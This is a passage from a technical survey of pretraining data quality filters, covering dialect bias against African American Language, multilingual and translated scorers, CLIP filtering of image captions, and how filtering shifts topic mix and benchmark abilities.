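Deas and colleagues next ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on documents from RedPajama-v2. The filters included DCLM's scorer, FineWeb-Edu's scorer and methods that prompt a large language model for a rating. Half of the documents had at least a 0.8 probability of being AAL, and the other half met the same threshold for mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the mainstream documents higher scores on average.

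This test uses the range of scores where the detector is least reliable. In C4, annotators found AAL features in only about 30% of the texts that the detector gave an AAL probability of 0.8 or more. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the supposed AAL documents contained no AAL, and the filters may have been removing keyword lists about hip-hop. The mainstream documents were also about 50% longer on average, and some filters give longer documents higher scores. The result is therefore good evidence that filters remove documents that the detector flags, but much weaker evidence that they remove AAL.

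Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that used Wikipedia alone as their example of good text. This is surprising because Wikipedia contains little AAL, but the documents' topics could explain it. In Lucy and colleagues' audit, the Wikipedia classifier put 21% of pages about music and bands in its top 10%. If many of the flagged documents were about musicians, a Wikipedia classifier might have scored them highly for their topic despite their language. Not every filter that used Wikipedia had this result. The Wikipedia perplexity model gave mainstream documents higher scores, and so did two classifiers that combined Wikipedia with books and other web pages.

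A second experiment used AAL from three known kinds of source: transcripts of conversations, hip-hop lyrics and tweets. Of the 16 filters, 11 scored the transcripts higher than both the lyrics and the tweets, and 12 scored the tweets higher than the lyrics. The same filter can therefore score AAL very differently depending on its source. The experiment can't show that filters penalize the dialect itself, because it included no transcripts, lyrics or tweets in mainstream English for comparison.

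Deas and colleagues also asked whether the AAL in training corpora resembles the way people speak. Nearly 12% of the flagged documents in C4 shared a sequence of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. Annotators judged that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found AAL features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating AAL on social media. Annotators also thought about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, though they agreed little on which ones. Keeping more of the flagged text would therefore not necessarily make a model better at AAL.

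### Topic, style and source

A group's pages can score low because of what they are about, how the group writes, or where the text comes from. Comparing groups' results alone doesn't show which cause is responsible. For example, a hypothetical filter keeps 30% of news pages and 5% of pages about home services, regardless of who wrote them. City writers produce four news pages for every page about home services, and rural writers do the reverse. The filter then keeps 25% of the city pages and 10% of the rural ones, solely because the two groups write about different subjects.

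The evidence is strongest for the effect of topic. In Lucy and colleagues' regression for the copy of GPT-3's scorer, the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring topics was about one standard deviation. The largest gap between continents was 0.09, and individuals scored 0.12 higher than organisations. In the TOEFL essays, changing the question also moved the score much more than writing better English did.

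Even there, topic and style are hard to separate. People tend to answer the question about travelling in a group with personal stories, and in the school newspapers, opinion pieces with words such as "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower than others of the same topic and length. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's rewriting experiment gives cleaner evidence that style affects scores, because the rewritten pages were supposed to keep the same facts. None of the three audits tested dialect in a similar way, by scoring the same page in AAL and in mainstream English.

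The sources of training data can affect which AAL is available before any filter runs. Transcripts of everyday AAL conversation get relatively high scores, but few are on the web. Deas and colleagues looked up the addresses of the flagged C4 texts in a list of about 99,000 popular websites and could match only 5%, mostly to entertainment sites. Relaxing the filter would mainly recover more of the same kind of text.

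A page's format can also depend on its topic and source. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection tested a widely used set of hand-written rules on the science, code and mathematics pages it had selected for training. The rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each domain, about 1.8 trillion in all. They can therefore discard technical pages without measuring their subject or who wrote them.

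The cause of the gap determines which remedy could work. Olmo 3's developers rank pages within each topic, which would remove the gap in the hypothetical case. This wouldn't help a group whose dialect lowers its scores on every topic. Changing a filter also can't recover text that was never in the crawl.

### What is known about current scorers

Most of this evidence concerns scorers that favour text resembling a reference corpus. Educational-value classifiers, which are trained to predict a large model's ratings, may penalise different writers. Deas and colleagues included FineWeb-Edu's scorer, but their comparison with mainstream English relied on the unreliable detector. No audit from 2026 appears to have tested such a classifier on text from known groups of writers.

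Related work addresses different questions. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) measures the prevalence of American English in training corpora, but doesn't test the filters that produced them. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026), which tries to recover useful pages from the low-scoring part of web collections, presents cultural specificity as a new criterion for choosing training text. If the criterion is new, earlier developers weren't explicitly checking for it.

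There is more evidence of bias in the large models that could supply the ratings. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that all 19 models it tested rated AAL as less professional in tone than mainstream English and AAL speakers as less educated. Fourteen of the models also rated AAL texts as less credible. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models score tweets from 1 to 5 for various traits. For positive traits, AAL tweets received more of the scores from 1 to 3, and mainstream tweets received more of the 4s and 5s.

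A small classifier trained on ratings with such a bias would probably learn some of it. But neither experiment had models rate educational value, and a model that rates a speaker lower might still recognise a good explanation of fractions. The size of the bias also varied a great deal. In the annotation study, 121 of the 304 combinations of model and task showed a statistically significant difference between the dialects.

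## What do filters do to other languages and to images?

The audits described so far mostly tested English text. A developer filtering Danish or Arabic pages needs a scorer for those languages, and much of the material for building one is in English or translated from it. The developer can have a large model rate the pages, with instructions in English or the local language, or translate the pages and run an English scorer on them. Collecting a reference corpus in each language avoids translation, but for many languages such a corpus is small or doesn't exist.

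Multilingual embedding models allow languages to share a scorer. These models cover 100 or more languages and tend to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings, whatever their language. A scorer trained on the embeddings of Swedish pages can therefore rate French pages too.

### A scorer for each language

Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, built scorers for FineWeb-2, a multilingual counterpart of FineWeb that is filtered mainly with hand-written rules. For each language, they trained a small network to distinguish up to 80,000 good examples from the same number of random FineWeb-2 pages. The good examples were exam questions, chatbot conversations, and instructions with answers, so these scorers give high scores to much the same kind of page as DCLM's. Some of the examples were originally in English,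 including MMLU questions professionally translated into 14 languages.

The supply of examples was uneven. Danish had too few without the Aya Collection, a huge set of automatically generated prompts and answers with no guarantee of quality. The German part of another source was mostly driving-licence exam questions.

The team tested the scorers by training 1-billion-parameter models on 119 billion tokens in each of five languages. They kept 10% of Chinese, German and French pages. For Arabic and Danish, they kept 56% and 65%, because a stricter threshold would have left too little text. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the best scorer. The knowledge test is a version of MMLU or its Chinese equivalent, and the inference test asks whether one sentence follows from another.

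| Language | Pages kept | Knowledge test, unfiltered → filtered | Inference test, unfiltered → filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 10% | 30.1 → 33.1 | 54.2 → 54.7 |
| French | 10% | 27.1 → 29.0 | 71.8 → 74.0 |
| German | 10% | 27.2 → 29.4 | 68.9 → 66.2 |
| Arabic | 56% | 38.9 → 40.1 | 70.1 → 65.7 |

Filtering also saved computing time, because models trained on filtered data matched the MMLU scores of models trained on unfiltered data with as little as 15% of the training tokens. But all the French and German models scored close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test, and MMLU was itself one of the sources of good examples. Removing pages that shared 13-word sequences with the French tests hardly changed the results, so copied questions are an unlikely explanation, though practice with the question format may still have helped.

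In German and Arabic, filtering lowered inference scores more than it raised knowledge scores, though each drop was measured in only one training run. In Danish, which had neither test, filtering raised accuracy on science questions from 25.6% to 26.5%.

Messmer and colleagues then released FineWeb2-HQ, a filtered dataset in 20 languages. It keeps 10% of the pages in every language, including Arabic and Danish, which they had filtered far less strictly in their main experiments.

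### Does a good page look the same in every language?

*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory in Lausanne, tested whether one scorer could serve many languages. It compared a scorer trained on examples from many languages with single-language scorers, again using models with 1 billion parameters. The pooled scorer raised average accuracy by 1.0 point in Spanish and by about 0.5 in Chinese and Arabic, and lowered it by 0.3 in French. Drawing a different random sample of training examples for the scorer could shift accuracy by 0.3 points in Arabic and 0.8 in French, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

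A scorer trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic ranked French pages almost as the French scorer did, with a correlation of 0.88. The model trained on the French pages it selected averaged 41.5%, compared with 40.9% for the French scorer's selection and 39.5% without filtering. A scorer trained on Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Romanian and Catalan had a lower correlation with the French scorer, 0.71. Turki and colleagues suggest that similar grammar interfered, but this scorer also learned from a different collection of good examples than the other two, which could explain the gap just as well.

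The scorer may transfer between languages because informative, coherent writing has something in common across them, which the embeddings capture. Turki and colleagues point out that it may instead have learned formatting, since the good examples in every language share Wikipedia's markup or the templates of instruction datasets. A scorer that had learned this formatting would still transfer well, but it would undervalue good writing in local genres that don't resemble either source.

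The threshold mattered about as much as the scorer. Keeping 15% of pages instead of 10% raised the French average from 40.6% to 42.1%. French accuracy on INCLUDE, which draws on academic and professional exams from many countries, rose from 42.2% to 47.3%. The Spanish average rose by 0.4 points. In Arabic, keeping 10% of pages instead of 56% lowered the average from 37.6% to 37.0%. Because the Arabic collection was small, the team had to repeat the remaining pages ten times, which may have caused the loss. A developer who trains on the Arabic part of FineWeb2-HQ must also choose between repeating pages and training on fewer tokens.

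### Translating the pages

A reference corpus in each language isn't strictly necessary. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, October 2026) had a large model translate about 5 million pages from FineWeb-2's 100 largest languages into English. They scored the translations with the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu scorers, then trained a network to predict those scores from embeddings of the original pages. The resulting scorer needs no translation, but it inherits the English scorers' preferences, so a Hindi page scores well if its English translation would have.

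The team kept the top 10% of pages in each language. It trained models with 1 billion parameters on English and 20 other languages. These averaged 38.5% without a learned filter, 41.4% with the adapted FineWeb-Edu scorer, 40.9% with the adapted DCLM scorer and 41.2% with Turki and colleagues' pooled scorer. At 8 billion parameters, the two adapted scorers' lead over the unfiltered data fell to 0.3–0.6 points, but there the team used filtered data only for the last 63 billion tokens, after 9.5 trillion tokens of earlier training.

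Sabolčec and colleagues also tested whether filtering harms regional and cultural knowledge. On INCLUDE, the filtered 8-billion-parameter models scored 38.2% and 38.6%, against 38.0% without the filter. On CulturalBench, which tests knowledge of customs in different countries, the model trained with the adapted FineWeb-Edu scorer averaged 61.6%, and the model trained with the pooled scorer averaged 61.4%. The model whose scorer had learned only from English pages averaged 59.3%. These results suggest that translation adds little bias of its own. The CulturalBench comparison can't show whether filtering reduces cultural knowledge, because every final-stage model in it used filtered data.

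When a language was missing from its training data, as Basque was in some runs, the adapted scorer still rated encyclopedia-style text above ordinary web pages, but it scored both lower than when the language was included. The lower scores do no harm if a developer keeps the top tenth of each language separately. A single threshold for all languages, however, would remove many more pages from the languages least represented in the scorer's training data.

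### When the same score means different things

An Arabic project shows that a fixed threshold can fail badly even within one language. AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025), in *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, trained three fastText scorers and tested them on 100 pages that people had labelled good or bad. Half of the pages were text extracted by Common Crawl, and the other half were extracted by a program that removes more menus and advertisements. On the Common Crawl half, two scorers were 94% and 92% accurate but had an F1 score of zero because they correctly identified none of the good pages.

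The published accuracy and F1 figures imply the following counts.

| Scorer's good examples | Common Crawl's text: good pages accepted (of 3) | Bad pages accepted (of 47) | Cleaner text: good pages accepted (of 23) | Bad pages accepted (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Wikipedia, news and a curated web collection | 0 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Wikipedia and FineWeb-2 | 3 | 22 | 22 | 3 |

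The Wikipedia scorer was 94% accurate because it rejected everything and 47 of the 50 pages were bad. Three good pages are too few to prove much, but the same scorer also rejected 21 of the 23 good pages in the cleaner text. The third scorer, whose good examples included ordinary Arabic web pages, accepted nearly all of those 23. Its bad examples also differed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the good examples caused the improvement. The Wikipedia scorer's ranking might still be useful if a developer lowered its threshold.

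The language of the instructions can also shift ratings. AlOtaibi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B rate 10,000 Arabic pages, first with FineWeb-Edu's English instructions and then with an Arabic translation. The Arabic instructions produced more scores of 0 and 1, which the team's filter counts as low quality. The team chose the English instructions, partly because the model followed them better. Filtering with a scorer trained on those ratings raised average accuracy over ten Arabic tests from 34.0% to 34.7%, but accuracy on Arabic inference fell from 59.0% to 56.0%. It also fell in Messmer and colleagues' experiment.

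Scorers sometimes give smaller languages higher marks than English for the same content. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (July 2026), Zhou, Resck and colleagues had eight models rate instructions and answers in English and in professional translations into 22 other languages. Four were general models given a rating scale from 1 to 5, and four were reward models, which developers train to score chatbot answers. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic versions tended to get the highest scores, and English, Italian and French versions some of the lowest. For the general models, the gap between languages was about half a point. For the reward models, a language's average score had a correlation of −0.81 with its share of Common Crawl, so languages with less text on the web tended to score higher.

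The usual test of such raters doesn't detect this, because it only measures how often a rater prefers the better of two answers in the same language. Many raters did so more than 90% of the time. But when Zhou and colleagues set one threshold for all languages, the share of answers above it differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. Subtracting a separate offset for each language cut the gap by 60.9% on average.

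The raters gave higher scores to text they were less certain about, but uncertainty didn't explain the whole effect. In conversational tasks within a single language, harder texts mostly got lower scores.

Zhou and colleagues tested short answers, and ratings of web pages may behave differently. If web page ratings behave the same way, a common threshold would let in too much poor Hindi text instead of removing too much good text. Zhou and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the Arabic one, since AlOtaibi and colleagues compared two sets of instructions on the same pages, not Arabic pages with English ones.

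### How CLIP filtering works

Filters for image data usually apply one threshold to every language. The images come from the web with their alt text, a description that site owners write for people who can't see the picture. Many of these descriptions are useless because they are just a file name or a string of search terms. Developers therefore look for pairs in which the text matches the image.

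CLIP, a model from OpenAI, has one network for images and another for text. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images with English text so that an image and its own caption get similar embeddings. To filter a collection, a developer computes the cosine similarity between the image embedding *u* and the text embedding *v*, and keeps the pair if

*u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|) ≥ *t*

where *t* is the threshold. LAION-400M, an open dataset of image–caption pairs, used 0.3. DataComp, the image benchmark that preceded DCLM, keeps the top 30% of pairs, which means a threshold of 0.243 for the larger of two CLIP models. The score measures how well CLIP can match a caption to a picture, so a perfect description in Thai may score low because CLIP learned from English.

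### What the DataComp filter kept

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's pool and compared the share of each kind of pair that passed. In a sample of 100,000 pairs, 35.5% had English captions, and 48% of those passed. If 30% of the whole sample passed, then about 20% of the pairs in all other languages combined passed, and English made up roughly 57% of the pairs that remained. After English, languages such as Spanish, Dutch and French had the highest pass rates.

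Web domains of non-Western countries mostly had the lowest pass rates, and American and British news sites passed more often than news sites elsewhere. Language explains much of this gap. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, the gap between Western and non-Western countries shrank and in some comparisons disappeared.

The results for groups of people are more mixed. Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than captions with other identity terms. Amazon's face-analysis software labelled more faces in the pool male than female, and male faces passed at a rate 3.8 percentage points higher, so the surplus of male over female images grew from 42% to 64%. Among young people, however, female faces passed more often.

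Hong and colleagues say that filtering generally tends to remove more from groups that are already rare, but their figures for race don't fit this pattern well. They grouped faces by how close their CLIP embeddings were to those of photographs of people who had stated their race. Images in the Asian group passed the filter least often. The white group, by far the largest, had the next lowest pass rate, followed by the Latino and then the Black group.

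All these group labels come from software or keywords, so some are wrong. A low pass rate may also reflect worse captions, since some groups' pictures may come from sites that rarely describe their images. The audit measured what the filter removed, but not how much of it was good.

The CLIP filter kept some unwanted material. DataComp's developers had already run a separate filter for sexual content, but 4,104 of about 400,000 sampled pairs still came from sites that the internet company Cloudflare classes as pornographic, extremist or violent. The CLIP filter kept 1,038 of these, or 25%, not far below its overall rate. It removed 200 of the 211 sexually explicit captions that the researchers found by reading. Images from stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any category, probably because sellers describe their pictures carefully. The material kept included unwatermarked thumbnails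 of pictures that customers normally pay to use, and worksheets that teachers sell online.

### What models lose when the captions are all English

To find out whether such losses matter, researchers have to train models on both the filtered and unfiltered data. In *No Filter* (2024), Pouget, Beyer and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this for the simplest filter, which keeps only English captions. They trained nine models similar to CLIP, each on 10 billion image–caption pairs. Three used only English captions, three used captions in all languages, and three used the same worldwide images with every caption translated into English.

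The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Dollar Street contains photographs of household objects from 63 countries and lists each family's income. GeoDE contains photographs of everyday objects from six world regions. ImageNet and COCO, the usual benchmarks, consist mostly of pictures from Western countries.

| Test | English captions only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
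| Dollar Street, objects | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE, objects | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Landmarks worldwide | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| ImageNet, objects | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |

The English-only models did better on the usual benchmarks but worse on the worldwide ones. A developer who checked only ImageNet and COCO would see the filter as an improvement. The clearest loss was in recognising landmarks. One English-only model labelled the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto.

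Recognition also varied with household income. The English-only models recognised 29.9% of objects from the poorest households and 62.4% from the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. With worldwide images and translated captions, the gap fell only to 27.4 points.

Removing the filter did little for household objects until the team also translated the captions. Without translation, accuracy on Dollar Street rose by only 0.3 points, well within the variation between runs. Models trained on few captions in each of the smaller languages probably gained little from worldwide images. Pouget and colleagues also found that the order of training mattered. Models trained first on worldwide data and then briefly on English pairs could match the English-only models on ImageNet and COCO while staying ahead on the worldwide tests. Models that started with English pairs didn't catch up on the worldwide tests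 after later training on worldwide data.

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same company, tested whether a much larger collection would help. The team compared training on 100 billion different pairs, each seen once, with training on 10 billion pairs, each seen ten times, so both used the same amount of computing. They filtered neither collection by quality or language. The largest model's accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 74.4% to 75.1%. A somewhat smaller model's accuracy at guessing where Dollar Street photographs came from rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. Accuracy at recognising the objects in those photographs improved far less, by about one point for the largest model, so the extra data mainly helped models tell places apart.

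Wang and colleagues also filtered their collection with CLIP, leaving 5 billion pairs. They report that the filter disproportionately excluded cultural contexts, and that this bias remained significant even at 100 billion examples. But the filtered set contained only English captions, so the result reflects both CLIP's similarity score and the removal of every other language.

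## Which abilities does filtering strengthen or weaken?

Like Pouget and colleagues' English-only filter for image captions, text filters strengthen some abilities and weaken others. The clearest evidence comes from comparing models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, so that only the choice of tokens differs. The unfiltered model trains on only a random sample of the pool, so these experiments compare filtering with random selection. They don't show what happens when a developer has enough compute to train on far more of the pool, which Mohri and colleagues study.

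### Two early experiments

In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Leo Gao tested the usual assumption in 2021 that stricter filtering always gave better training data. Gao used a rebuilt version of GPT-3's quality scorer and its random thresholds, at six settings that discarded between 41% and 93% of documents, and kept 40 gigabytes of the remaining text from each. Gao then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on these sets for the same number of steps and evaluated them on 13 tests.

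Average accuracy rose at first and then fell as the filter became stricter. Some tests showed no clear trend, but most of the others followed this pattern. The best setting varied from test to test but was almost never the strictest. OpenAI's filter was stricter than any of these settings, discarding about 98.7% of documents by Gao's estimate.

Gao blames Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people optimise for it. A mild filter mostly removes junk, but a strict one also removes decent pages and tends to keep those that superficially resemble the reference corpus, in this case pages linked from Reddit. To check this, Gao trained another classifier to recognise text that resembled books. The share of book-like documents stayed about level until the filter was discarding 60% of the pool, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear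 earlier. Scores on LAMBADA, a test drawn from books, also fell, but only once the filter was discarding about 20 percentage points more of the pool. Gao suggests that the test and the book collection differ too much for the two declines to coincide. The missing text is a plausible cause of the lower scores, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, compared how filtering affects performance on different subjects. They filtered C4 with the classifier Google used for its PaLM and GLaM models, which treats Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as good text. Separately, they removed toxic text with Perspective API, a scorer trained on online comments that people rated for insults, threats and profanity. They then trained 1.5-billion-parameter models and fine-tuned each one on every task before testing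 it. The table shows the percentage change in question-answering performance compared with a model trained on unfiltered C4.

| Source or type of questions | Mild quality filter (91% of data kept) | Strict quality filter (46% kept) | Strict toxicity filter (61% kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | +1.2 | −1.2 | −3.8 |
| Web pages | +0.7 | +0.8 | −4.4 |
| Books | −2.2 | −6.7 | −1.4 |
| Biomedicine | +6.1 | +1.7 | −2.5 |
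| Academic subjects | +6.4 | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| Common sense | +4.7 | +2.0 | −1.3 |
| Contrast sets (slightly altered questions) | +6.1 | +4.2 | −3.5 |
| Average | +2.5 | +0.7 | −2.7 |

The mild quality filter improved results on every category of question except books, where results got worse. The strict filter tripled the decline on books and reduced most of the gains, much as in Gao's experiment. These effects would have been hard to predict from the classifier's scores, which ranked books among the best text and biomedical and academic writing among the worst.

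Unlike Gao, Longpre and colleagues didn't add text to the filtered datasets to make them equal in size. The quality filter's gains came despite the smaller dataset, but the toxicity filter's losses may be partly due to having less text.

Filtering out toxic text also made models worse at recognising it. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned the models to detect offensive or hateful language and tested them on three collections of labelled examples. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data did worst, so fine-tuning didn't make up for what they missed in pretraining. Removing the 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores instead gave the best results on all three collections. Developers who want a model for content moderation therefore have a reason to keep toxic text in its pretraining data.

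The quality filter improved recognition of toxic text by about 2%, and performance was still rising at the strictest setting. In both C4 and the Pile, the most toxic documents had higher predicted quality than the least toxic ones, perhaps because books contain well-edited prose along with swearing and sex.

Longpre and colleagues also removed one source at a time from the Pile. Removing PubMed lowered performance on biomedical questions by 5.8%. But removing the academic papers raised performance on academic questions by 2.2%, while removing Common Crawl, which made up 27% of the data, lowered it by 5.9%. A broad crawl can apparently contribute more to a subject than a specialised collection, so the mix of subjects in the crawl matters.

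### An unplanned change of subject

A quality filter changes that mix even if its developers never choose which subjects to keep. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured the change for two popular scorers. They started with 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text that had passed hand-written rules and deduplication. Small classifiers, trained to copy a large model's labels, assigned each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The researchers then kept the 30 billion tokens that scored highest under each scorer. The table gives each category's share of the filtered text divided by its share of the original.

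| Topic or format | FineWeb-Edu's scorer | DCLM's scorer |
|---|---|---|
| History | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Science and technology | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Health | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Home and hobbies | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Games | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Entertainment | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Fashion and beauty | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| *Format:* encyclopedia-style articles | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| *Format:* academic writing | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| *Format:* question-and-answer forums | 1.5 | 3.2 |
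| *Format:* creative writing | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| *Format:* comments and discussion forums | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| *Format:* product pages | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Because 15% of all tokens survived, these ratios imply that FineWeb-Edu's scorer kept about 60% of the text on history and 3% of that on entertainment. The beekeepers' thread would probably be classified as a hobby page by topic and a discussion forum by format. FineWeb-Edu's scorer halves the share of both categories, while DCLM's reduces the share of hobby pages but increases that of discussion forums.

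*CuraWeb* describes a similar concentration in the published FineWeb-Edu dataset, where the three largest subjects account for 48.2% of documents, compared with 26.5% for the three largest in CuraWeb's corpus.

Wettig and colleagues trained a model with about 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens from each selection. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes a random sample of the same pool for comparison.

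| Test | Random sample | FineWeb-Edu's scorer | DCLM's scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 30.3 | 34.3 | 33.4 |
| ARC, easier science questions | 62.2 | 71.9 | 71.4 |
| ARC, harder science questions | 34.0 | 42.3 | 39.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 57.5 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 71.3 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 49.9 | 47.9 | 50.7 |
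| Average of nine tests | 51.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 |

Both scorers greatly improved results on school science. FineWeb-Edu's scorer also lowered accuracy on all three tests of everyday knowledge, by 1.4 to 2.0 points. Each drop is small enough that it could be due to chance in a single training run, but the subject mix is a reason to take the drops seriously.

Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on random data mixes and fitted a model to the results to predict the best mix for a given test. For MMLU, the predicted best mix had over six times the usual share of science and technology. For HellaSwag, it had nearly three times the usual share of home and hobbies, twice the share of fashion and beauty, and almost six times the share of tutorials. FineWeb-Edu's scorer heavily cuts hobbies and fashion and only doubles the share of tutorials.

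The researchers then set the share of each topic and format to suit both MMLU and HellaSwag, and used FineWeb-Edu's scorer only to rank pages within each combination. HellaSwag accuracy rose from 56.0% to 62.5%, while MMLU barely changed. PIQA rose from 69.9% to 73.3%, although they hadn't chosen the mix to suit PIQA. The scorer's mix of topics and formats therefore probably caused much of the earlier loss.

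The mix of topics and formats also accounts for much of the benefit. Wettig and colleagues copied the shares of topics and formats that each scorer produced, but picked pages at random within each topic and format. For FineWeb-Edu's scorer, this kept 84% of the gain in average accuracy and 73% of the gain on MMLU. Copying only the topics kept 29% of the average gain, and copying only the formats kept 33%. For DCLM's scorer, copying both kept 35% of the average gain, so most of its benefit came from choosing among pages with the same topic and format. The researchers suggest DCLM's scorer may detect features their categories don't capture, such as misspellings or factual errors.

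Copying only the mix also worsened the prediction of ordinary web text less than training on the FineWeb-Edu scorer's selection did. On held-out pages from the original pool, perplexity was 12.1 for the model trained on a random sample, 12.9 when only the mix was copied, and 14.7 for the model trained on the scorer's selection. Copying the mix therefore produced most of the benchmark gain with about a third of the increase in perplexity. Some of the increase is harmless, since the held-out pages include advertisements and spam, but some may reflect losses that the nine tests don't measure.

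### Recovering useful pages from lower bands

A page with a low score may still be very useful for a particular ability if the score combines many properties. *Unlocking Latent Value*, which researchers at Amazon published in June 2026, tested this on the company's proprietary English web corpus. A combination of three scorers had divided the corpus into 200 bands, and conventional training mixes draw mainly on the top band, 200. The team selected pages from bands 191–199, the "middle tier", and from bands 150–190.

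Both groups rank high. The lower group has about five times as many tokens as the middle tier and four to five times as many bands, which suggests that the bands are similar in size. If so, even band 150 ranks above roughly three quarters of the corpus, which the experiment didn't test.

The team described each page by 14 properties. Twelve came from an existing scheme and included the depth of reasoning and the education a reader needs. The two new properties were timeliness, which ranges from breaking news to "completely evergreen" material such as scientific laws, and cultural specificity, which ranges from local notices to culturally universal subjects such as mathematics. A large model labelled 14 million pages for the new properties, and an existing classifier supplied the other labels. The team then trained a small network to reproduce all the labels with less compute.

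To find useful properties, the Amazon team trained models on 42.8 billion tokens of text that shared one value of one property, such as being completely evergreen. The team then combined the five most promising properties into 12 rules and tested those the same way. The best rule overall kept only pages that were completely evergreen, needed at least a high-school education, and involved at least intermediate reasoning. The rule kept 10.3% of the middle tier.

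The team measured performance as answer loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The table compares the losses of a model trained on the selected pages with those of a model trained on the unfiltered top band, after each had trained on 56.6 billion tokens. A negative number means the selected pages led to a lower loss.

| Test | Pages selected from bands 191–199 | Pages selected from bands 150–190 |
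|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | −2.5% | +18% |
| Minerva-Math (harder mathematics) | −10.9% | +14% |
| HumanEval (programming) | −13.7% | −12.3% |
| MBPP (programming) | −13.7% | −11.1% |

The middle tier's advantage averaged 6.7% on the two mathematics tests, which the team calls reasoning, and 13.7% on programming. These percentages are reductions in loss, not increases in the number of problems solved. Pages from the lower bands beat the top band on programming but not on mathematics. Outsiders can't repeat any of these experiments on the same data.

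The comparison also favours the middle tier, because the team selected pages from it but left the top band unfiltered. The evergreen pages in band 200 did better on their own than the whole band, and the full rule might have helped there too. The results therefore show that the score misses useful properties, but not that middle-tier pages are generally better than those at the top.

Some of the improvement may again come from a change in the mix of text types. In the middle tier, news and editorials made up 88.9% of the most time-sensitive text but 0.6% of the evergreen text, which was mostly reference and educational material. The middle tier beat the unfiltered top band on mathematics and programming once it was limited to evergreen pages.

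Filtering affected broad knowledge differently. On MMLU, the best rule gave an answer loss 2.0% lower than the unfiltered middle tier but 3.8% higher than the top band. Two strict rules that favoured practical, procedural pages raised MMLU loss by more than 5% compared with the unfiltered middle tier, while a looser rule that kept 23.3% of the text lowered it by 4.3%.

Selecting culturally universal pages had a similar drawback. It improved results on all four mathematics and programming tests but slightly lowered MMLU scores. The Amazon team attributes the decline to the loss of material on law, social science and regional history. The loss of local knowledge may be larger than the scores suggest, because MMLU covers only the kind that appears in exams and not, for example, how a town celebrates its festival.

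### Can benchmarks detect the loss?

Developers also use benchmarks to design filters, which makes the same benchmarks a poor way to check for side effects. Penedo and colleagues used HellaSwag and other tests to choose FineWeb-Edu's threshold. DCLM's developers chose their combination of chatbot answers and Reddit explanations by comparing benchmark results for different reference corpora. An ability that none of these tests measures could decline at every step without anyone noticing.

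*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), by researchers then at Apple, makes this indirect process explicit. Their method, BETR, ranks a sample of 10 million web pages by similarity to each of more than 14,000 training examples from ten benchmarks. A page scores highly if it ranks near the top for any one example. A fastText classifier learns to predict these scores and then scores the full pool.

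BETR was 2.1 times as compute-efficient as DCLM's filter on the ten benchmarks, and did better on nine of them. The researchers had removed text that overlapped with the test questions, so the gain shouldn't come from copied answers. But they report that targeting the standard benchmarks came "at the cost of broader capabilities". When they targeted 39 other benchmarks instead, their models' scores on the original ten still matched or beat those of models trained with existing filters. A benchmark gain can therefore reflect broad improvement, but scores on the original ten alone wouldn't have shown which models had broader abilities. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* also found that ARC-Easy scores can improve while a model gets worse at predicting its reference corpus.

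Another problem is that DCLM's scorer gives very high ranks to pages containing benchmark questions, according to *Gaperon*. *Gaperon* also found about 24% of MMLU's questions word for word in the training data for OLMo-2, which used DCLM's scorer, compared with 1% in the data for OLMo-1, which used a different scorer. The two datasets differ in other ways, and some matches are uninformative because the question is a stock phrase.

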